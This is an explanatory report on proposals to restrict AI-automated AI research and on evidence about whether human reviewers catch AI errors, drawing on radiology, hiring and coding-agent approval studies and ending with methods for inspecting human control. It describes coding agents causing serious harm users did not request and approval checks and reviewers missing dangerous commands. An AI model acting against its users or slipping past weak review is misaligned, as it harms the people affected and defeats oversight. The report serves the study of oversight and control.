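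Automated AI research speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency needs less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it needs more. Suppose automated researchers take 12 months to achieve the first doubling. They run on that software, so the same computers can then do twice as much research in a month. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27.

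In the fast case, the doubling periods add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. Real progress couldn't keep accelerating like that, if only because experiments need computing power. But even a few rapid doublings might leave little time to notice that a new model was dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* explains why a company would want automated researchers. They could work day and night, and a company that had just trained its first one would already have the hardware to run many copies, because training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it.

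This argument supports a ban on research that AI does without people more directly than a ban on AI assistance. While engineers still choose the experiments and check the results, their working hours limit how fast the research can go. But companies can remove these human decisions one at a time, saving money with each. If legislators wait to act until no human decisions remain, most of the useful ones may already be gone.

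Some people who build these systems want a ban on superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree, because the people who signed the statement volunteered to do so.

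### Ordinary research and signatures

Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw the models laboratories already use. People could debate whether METR's estimate amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier, and the sponsors say today's models automate research. This vagueness is more serious because a person who recklessly breaks certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. An engineer therefore needs to know whether the law allows an experiment before she starts it.

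The sponsors could reply that they intend to stop the most powerful current models, and that the pause is explicit about this. That answers the objection that the bill would cover those models by accident. But it doesn't address the cases of the hospital or the engineer with the parameter search, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's description of the measure as targeting AI that works without human input.

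An exemption for human-directed research creates the opposite risk. A company could automate every step and hire someone to press "start" between rounds, which would happen only four times a year if each round took three months. That person would be explicitly approving each new model, much as the logistics manager approved 60 dismissals.

The tests for meaningful review in data protection law would rule out the most obvious version of this, but they apply to one decision about one person. A new model results from thousands of choices, and an engineer could carefully examine a dozen of them without reviewing the ones that matter.

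Legislators could instead require people to set terms before the work begins, such as the purpose of the run, its computing budget, the data and the tests the new model must pass. Any change outside the plan would need a new human decision. The FDA's change control plans for medical software work this way. The approach would be harder to apply to AI research, since a laboratory may not know what a more capable model can do until after training it. None of the four bills, as published or described so far, contains such a scheme.

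Opponents of any ban also point to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September against smothering American innovation and predicted that the US would "lose the race to China", according to Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Khanna proposes a treaty in response, arguing that China doesn't want to lose control of its models either. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that his principles for a US–China agreement include a global pause on recursive self-improvement, with verification. Inspectors would have the same difficulty verifying the pause as they have with autonomous weapons, because a data centre looks the same from outside whether an engineer or an agent chose the experiment.

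### A speed limit, or monitoring first

On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing the use of AI to build more advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. He calls this kind of rule a "speed limit" that would keep humans in the loop. He rejects a pause or ban as infeasible and undesirable, and his company has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding one.

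A waiting period would let a company keep doing research with its older models while it examined the new one. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six. An inspector can also check a date far more easily than the quality of a decision. But a waiting period wouldn't require the company to do anything useful with the time, and regulators would still have to define what counts as developing a successor. If completing one line of code counts, the company's engineers can't use its best programming tool for two or three months. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how much code the new model can write before it does count.

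Casar answered Amodei by repeating his call for a ban. But in an interview released on 11 November, he also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, smaller than his own bill, that might attract Republicans. When asked how the ban would work, he referred to his existing bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

Monitoring first would help legislators write a better definition. Evaluators could find out how many of the changes entering a new model people still examine, which would show Congress how much work a ban on unreviewed changes would stop. The ban would stop little work if people examined nearly every change, but more if half went unreviewed. This approach has some support within the industry. Rep. George Whitesides presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies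 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

The share of work that goes unreviewed can mislead as a measure of human control. One laboratory might make 1,000 changes to its training code and have engineers review only the ten that affect what the model learns to value, so its unreviewed share would be 99%. A second laboratory might review 990 spelling corrections and formatting changes but not the ten that affect the model's values, and report 1%, even though the first is much better controlled. Evaluators might notice this because they could ask for the methods behind the estimates as well as the estimates.

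A more basic weakness of the monitoring bill is that it relies on agreements between the government and the companies. Evaluators would have authority to *request* internal figures, but Whitesides's release mentions no penalty for refusing and no level of automation at which restrictions would begin. Congress could set such a level in advance, for example by requiring approval for further training once unreviewed changes of a certain kind exceeded a fixed share. Otherwise, legislators would start negotiating a ban only after the figures had risen, and a company on the fast path in Forethought's model might train several new AI models before they finished.

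## Does a human approval step change the outcome?

Most of the rules described so far rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The housing officer can refuse to sign a rejection, and the office manager can refuse the chairs. Studies of how often such reviewers catch mistakes come mainly from hospitals, with some on recruiters, lenders and programmers. Reviewers generally do worse than the rules assume, although a few conditions seem to help.

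### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that prescribe such oversight. Oversight here means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score.

Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when they mostly cannot. People can fail by accepting too many of an algorithm's outputs or by rejecting the wrong ones. London police who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

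Green also argues that oversight rules can shield bad systems. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green responds that if the court didn't trust the score on its own, it had little evidence for trusting it with a judge involved. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on a frontline employee who neither chose nor designed the system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion".

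Green doesn't want governments to automate these decisions instead. Green's proposal would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm.

The first half of the argument has exceptions. Green himself notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Calling the judges' overrides harmful is also partly a value judgement, since a judge may give public safety more weight than the score does, though that doesn't excuse the racial gap. The second half is stronger because it requires only that agencies rely on reviewers without checking whether they help, even if some do.

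### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

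When the AI's suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. Its error rate was also very high, at 30% of the main set. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 images without the AI.

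In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with a commercial product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI.

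On the 14 healthy cases where the software raised a false alarm, the same readers correctly cleared 39% with its help, up from 21% without it. A possible reason is that the software attaches a score to each alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when they worked alone. The software's highest score on the image was 35 out of 100, and only two readers marked it when they had the software's help. The low score may have reassured them, just as the lack of an alarm reassured them about the missed cancers.

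Less experienced readers may not dismiss false alarms so easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 of 30 times both with and without AI.

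These experiments focus on the machine's errors, so they can't show whether AI does more good than harm. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports a study in which AI support improved cancer detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. A tool can help on average and still make people less likely to catch its mistakes.

### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

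Reviewers of decisions about people have their own biases. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 decisions, each time choosing between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen had done.

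One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" model that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those working alone had favoured women, while those using the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but didn't reduce bias by nationality.

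Yet the overseers did not follow either model very closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries emphasise different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

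Both summaries fit the data. An influence too weak to notice in one person's 12 choices can still shift the result for thousands of applicants. An employer could cite frequent overrides as proof of independent review while the model's bias was still affecting the decisions.

The experiment is closer to office work than the mammography studies are, but the professionals earned only a few euros and never met an applicant. The generic model used all the information they saw about the applicants. Most of them would have earned more by following either model every time.

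### When review lowers accuracy

A language model can cite sources, which should make its answers easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the model's answer and sources and could change their own answer.

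Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician was right and the system wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. This happened in 8 of the 23 cases where the physician thought a cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of the other 25. The numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the difference, because questions on which a wrong answer looks well supported may be harder.

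Most studies of this kind compare people who have AI with people who don't. An organisation considering an approval step instead needs to compare AI plus a reviewer with AI alone. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians using it corrected 31 of its 92 errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it had been right, so they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

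In general, review reduces the number of errors only if this holds:

**machine's error rate × share of its errors caught > share of right outputs × share of those spoiled**

The physicians caught 34% of the system's errors but changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the system is wrong in more than about 24% of cases, and here it was wrong in 12.5%. But the questions came from public benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions based on newer case reports, the same design with a model from the same family was right only 62% of the time, so physician review could well have improved accuracy there.

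The inequality weights all errors equally, but errors rarely do equal harm. Refusing a harmless command delays a programmer by a minute, while approving a harmful one might destroy a database. An approval step before an irreversible action can therefore be worthwhile even if most of its refusals are mistaken.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials with physicians that had similar results. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnosis. In a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone in any of these trials.

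### What users of coding agents approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It also described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97%.

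An approval rate doesn't show whether anyone is paying attention. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97. A user who refuses three at random also approves 97, but lets through nearly all the dangerous ones. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything, but someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because the plan is dangerous.

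To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, which blocks risky actions without asking the user, stopped 89% of the same commands.

The company published these figures to justify making automatic approval the default, so they need independent replication. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a programmer might be more careful with a live customer database. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

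The testers would have added little as a second check. The software missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if human and software misses had been independent. People and software apparently tend to overlook the same commands, much as Ghanem suspects two AI models do.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

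Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasises that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

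The interruption figures can't show whether a human approval step changes the outcome, because nobody counted the mistakes that users should have interrupted but didn't. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more steering.

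### Why review becomes nominal

**Workload** is the most visible cause in the agent data. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but part of it may occur because testers who click quickly without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Reviewers find it harder to stay alert when errors are rare. Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that readers miss more disease as it becomes rarer. He puts the rate in North American breast screening at about 0.4%, whereas two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' test set were cancers. Readers who expect to find almost nothing may therefore miss more than the experiment suggests. People supervising an agent that rarely makes mistakes would face the same problem, so they may miss a larger share of its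 errors as it improves.

How much time pressure affects a review depends on what the reviewer can see. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI displayed no alarms and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. Those times are shorter than the housing officer's 48 seconds per applicant, but the radiologists had the image in front of them. An officer who has to open a file, read it and check a rule needs far longer. A manager who introduces AI to save time may also resent the extra minutes that careful review takes.

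**Without independent information**, a reviewer can contribute little. The Allegheny staff had information about each family besides the score, which may be why they could spot bad scores. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such extra information, and neither did the logistics manager for the 56 dismissals where she saw only a rank and a score.

**Blame for overriding** is a plausible explanation, but there is less evidence for it. An employee who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong has to justify the decision alone, while one who followed it can point to the software. Green's account of blame shifting to frontline staff suggests that following the system may not protect employees, but they can still believe it does. The thirteen recruiters and bankers who took part in follow-up interviews or workshops put their employer's interests before their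 own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also said that they rarely learned whether a decision had been right, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single commands, which suggests that they think harder about a few substantial choices than about hundreds of small ones. In Anthropic's February study, the company's own model classified only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents as irreversible. A company that asked for approval only at those steps would spare its staff almost all the prompts. But no experiment here measured whether people catch more errors when they see fewer prompts. Modest filtering may also change little. Wolfe calculates that removing half the mammograms would raise the cancer rate among the rest only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

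Reviewers who commit to an answer before they see the machine's have something to compare it with, but the measured benefit is small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations. Radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it first, and in 61 of 180 when they judged first. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, but still abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers when the system was wrong.

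People who change their answer after seeing an AI's output aren't always deferring to it, though. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their rating after seeing the AI's output cited trust in the AI about as often as they cited a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

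Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output works best if the AI isn't given their answer either. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a language model may repeat a clinician's view as if it were independent analysis, which the clinician would then mistake for a second opinion.

*Explanations.* In Pesapane and colleagues' study, heatmaps showing which parts of the image led to the AI's recommendation roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, whether they judged the image before or after seeing its advice. The heatmap session seems to have come last, so practice may account for some of the improvement. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. An explanation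 probably helps most when it exposes a mistake, such as by highlighting an irrelevant part of the image. A citation that seems to support a wrong answer makes the mistake harder to notice.

According to AuntMinnie, Taib and colleagues want vendors to minimise the number of cancers their software misses, because readers may dismiss its false alarms. But they don't want more alarms overall, since more alarms went with longer reading times. Lowering the score at which an alarm appears would normally produce more alarms, so vendors would probably need more accurate software to meet both aims. An office with mainly junior staff shouldn't count on them to dismiss false alarms, because false alarms strongly swayed the inexperienced readers of brain scans.

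None of these experiments compared trained reviewers with untrained ones. Experience helped the radiologists but takes years to acquire. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten cases the system got right, to establish its credibility, which suggests that training on only correct cases could backfire. Practice cases that include machine errors, with prompt feedback, might better teach reviewers to check the output.

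### From the experiments to the office

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, treats applying the mammography results even to ultrasound as extrapolation. Office work is less similar to mammography than ultrasound is, although some office tasks resemble the experiments more than others.

| Evidence | Closest office task | How well it carries over |
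|---|---|---|
| Radiologists and missed cancers | Checking files that software marked as unproblematic | The direction probably does, the percentages don't |
| Recruiters and lenders | Choosing applicants from a ranked list | Fairly well, though real choices involve interviews and higher stakes |
| Physicians and cited sources | Checking a drafted decision that quotes rules | Moderately: staff can open the rule, if they have time |
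| Testers and dangerous commands | Approving many small steps by an agent | Well for repetitive prompts, poorly for decisions that staff will have to defend |

Suppose 15 of the housing officer's 300 rejections that morning are wrong. She will probably catch one at most if she performs like Anthropic's testers late in a session, but she will catch about five if she performs like the physicians.

Now suppose the office filters the pile so that she sees only the 60 most doubtful cases, which contain 12 of the 15 errors. She has four minutes for each instead of 48 seconds. But she never sees the other three errors, and at the physicians' catch rate of one third, she would find four errors instead of five. She would find more errors with the smaller pile only if the extra time raised her catch rate above 42%.

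## How can an inspector measure the degree of human control?

The catch rates in the housing office estimates came from physicians and software testers, because nobody had measured the officer's own rate. To assess her control, an inspector would need to test her in her own office, with her own files and deadlines, and would need to know what to test for. Two accounts divide control into conditions that an inspector can check. One covers the whole arrangement of people and machines, and the other covers the human reviewer.

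### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The theory requires that whatever produces the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help in the street fails the first requirement, because even a strong reason to go out doesn't move him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

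The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. It must also be set up to respond correctly if the facts change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A good record on familiar cases therefore proves little. An inspector has to change a fact that should matter, then one that shouldn't, and see whether the output changes in each case.

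The second is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well.

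Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A decision can also be under human control and still be wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is to blame because she has control of it.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

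- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks exist and which action would reduce them.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available action and carry it through. Someone whose job is so dull that their attention inevitably drifts fails this condition, as does someone who is badly short of sleep.
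- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much a given job requires.

### One reviewer under both accounts

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to recommend which claimants' payments to suspend for suspected fraud. A reviewer confirms or overrides 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her screen shows the recommendation, a score and three reasons. The claimant's file is in another program, which takes a minute to load. If she overrides a recommendation, she must write a report to her team leader. Overrides she enters after four o'clock miss the nightly payment run, so the claimant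 loses that month's money anyway.

The software gives a lot of weight to frequent changes of address because the fraudsters in its training data moved often, but people fleeing a violent partner also move often.

An inspector would find that the reviewer falls short on each of the four conditions. She lacks causal power after four o'clock. She has little epistemic access, because loading a file takes most of her 72 seconds. Few people could stay attentive through 400 similar cases, so her self-control is doubtful by the afternoon. She may want to protect claimants, but she must write a report for every override, and Sterz and colleagues warn that such a duty can discourage people from overriding.

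An inspector who looked for tracking and tracing would first find that the software responds to changes of address when it should respond to fraud, much as the other program responded to snow. The inspector would then find that nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The supplier's engineers know how much addresses affect the score but regard suspensions as the agency's responsibility. The agency's director accepts that responsibility but believes that the score measures fraud. The reviewer doesn't know about the weighting or the director's belief.

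The two diagnoses lead to different repairs, so an inspector should check for both kinds of failure. If the reviewer had ten minutes per case and her overrides took effect at once, she could do her job, but the software would still send her the wrong people. If the engineers corrected the weighting and the director learned how the score works, the tracking and tracing conditions might both be met while her review stayed as poor as before.

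### The inspection

Five questions cover most of what the two accounts require. For each question, the inspector can ask for documents and then run a test that doesn't rely on those documents.

| Question | What to ask for | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse? | Job descriptions, targets, overrides by each reviewer | Ask reviewers what happened after their last override |
| What did they see? | A copy of the screen as it was at the time | Use a case whose decisive fact is only in the file |
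| How long did they have? | Caseloads, working hours, time per case | Time a careful review of randomly chosen cases |
| Did refusal take effect? | The final outcome of each override | Enter overrides at different times of day and follow them |
| What do the logs prove? | Who can edit them, and what creates an entry | Try to reconstruct ten decisions from the logs alone |

*Refusal.* A job description can grant authority that managers take away in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could officially override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. An inspector who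 had read only the rules would have concluded that all advisers were free to override the software.

Inspectors can examine targets, bonuses and the extra work that an override causes as indirect evidence of reviewers' intentions, which they can't observe. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that a motivating job makes suitable intentions more likely. Interviews also help, but they need careful interpretation. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. A reviewer who says she didn't understand a case may therefore need more power as well as more training.

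*Information.* In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). An inspector could test the benefits reviewer with cases where the claimant's file contains a letter from a women's refuge that the algorithm doesn't have. If she suspends claimants with these letters as often as others, she probably isn't reading the letters.

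None of the laws described earlier sets a minimum review time, but an inspector can work one out for a particular job. If careful colleagues need five minutes per case, a reviewer can properly review at most 96 cases in eight hours. A reviewer who signs 400 in that time can have examined at most 24% of them that carefully.

### Approval records and evidence of examination

A log entry with a reviewer's name, a time and the word "approved" proves that someone or something used the reviewer's account to approve the case, but not that the reviewer read anything.

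A reviewer who examines a case may open the file before deciding, ask the claimant for a missing document, or write a note mentioning a fact that wasn't on her screen. Records of these actions don't prove that she considered the case, since she may open a file without reading it or paste the same note into 40 cases. A lack of such records is often stronger evidence that she didn't. If the file was available only through the review program and she never opened it there, she can't have relied on its contents.

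An average review time can conceal large differences between cases. Suppose the log shows that the reviewer opened 60 of the day's 400 files and spent three minutes on each. That leaves about 53 seconds for each of the others, although the average is still 72. This might be sensible if she chose the 60 most doubtful cases but poor practice if she chose the first 60 of the day, so the inspector has to check which files she opened.

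The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends recording and analysing every override, and also sampling the decision logs at a fixed rate, such as 10%, with both positive and negative outcomes in the sample. Sampling can catch the errors that a reviewer missed, which are among the decisions she approved. Many organisations will naturally study only overrides, where a person visibly intervened, and so won't find these errors.

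Even a complete log is useful only to someone who can recognise a mistake in it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that further review can make up for an auditor's carelessness but not for a lack of understanding. If the first auditor wrongly believes that moving house indicates fraud, a second auditor who shares that belief will approve the same wrong suspensions.

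### A test with planted errors

The most direct way to measure whether a reviewer catches errors is to plant some in her caseload. Suppose the inspector adds 100 fictional claimants to one week's work, and for each one the software recommends a suspension that is clearly wrong, for example because it has mixed up two people's incomes. The reviewer handles 2,000 cases that week, including the planted ones. She overrides 30 of the 100 planted errors and 38 of the 1,900 other recommendations, which are assumed to be correct for now.

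Her hit rate is 0.30 and her false-alarm rate is 38 ÷ 1,900, or 0.02. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong. Errors give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and she overrides a case when the impression passes her personal threshold. In the basic model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses, the impressions in each group form a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

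**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Here z(0.30) is about −0.52 and z(0.02) is about −2.05, so d′ is about 1.53. A reviewer who can't tell errors from correct cases at all has a d′ of zero.

Now compare her with two colleagues:

| Reviewer | Planted errors overridden, of 100 | Other cases overridden, of 1,900 | Override rate | d′ |
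|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | 30 | 38 | 3.4% | 1.53 |
| A colleague who overrides at random | 3.4 on average | 64.6 on average | 3.4% | 0 |
| A more suspicious colleague | 50 | 120 | 8.5% | 1.53 |

The first two have the same override rate, but one recognises many errors and the other does no better than chance. The third overrides two and a half times as often as the first because she has set a lower threshold, but she is no better at telling errors from correct outputs.

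An inspector can therefore learn very little about a reviewer from an override rate alone. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, Spanish software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably says that this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. As with the approval rates for Claude Code, an inspector can't answer those questions from the figure alone.

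Sensitivity also leaves out the errors a reviewer introduces. The reviewer left 70 planted errors uncorrected and added 38 of her own, so 108 of the 2,000 decisions were wrong after her review, compared with 100 before it. These totals count every error equally, but a family that wrongly loses its income suffers more than an agency that wrongly continues a payment. The inspector should therefore report both kinds of error and let someone accountable for the choice decide how to weight them.

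An inspector should separately measure the reviewer's decision threshold, which is how much evidence the reviewer demands before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can conceal a change in this threshold. It finds that systems which help people test a hypothesis leave the threshold about where it would be without AI. An inspector can look for a shift by having the reviewer judge some cases without seeing the software's recommendation. The EDPS checklist also recommends testing staff periodically without the system's support.

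The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. If the reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the true hit rate plausibly lies between about 22% and 40%. If the reviewer catches three of ten, it could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, a range too wide to be of much use to the agency.

### What planted errors can't settle

The calculation treated the 1,900 other recommendations as correct, but in a live service some of them will be wrong. If ten of the reviewer's 38 "false alarms" corrected the software's mistakes about real claimants, the calculation wrongly counted those ten decisions against her. Someone independent should therefore check those 38 cases, along with a random sample of the ones she approved.

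People sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but unfairness is harder to establish than inaccuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a supplier of hiring software that sets minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness. It is unclear whether an employer's reviewer has to accept that test. If she overrides a shortlist that passes the test but seems unfair to her, the inspector could count the override as a hit or a false alarm. Planted errors therefore work best when they are beyond dispute, such as another person's income in the file.

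The same paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias influenced a reviewer. A planted-error test would give the expert some data from the reviewer's own work, though the influence would still be difficult to prove.

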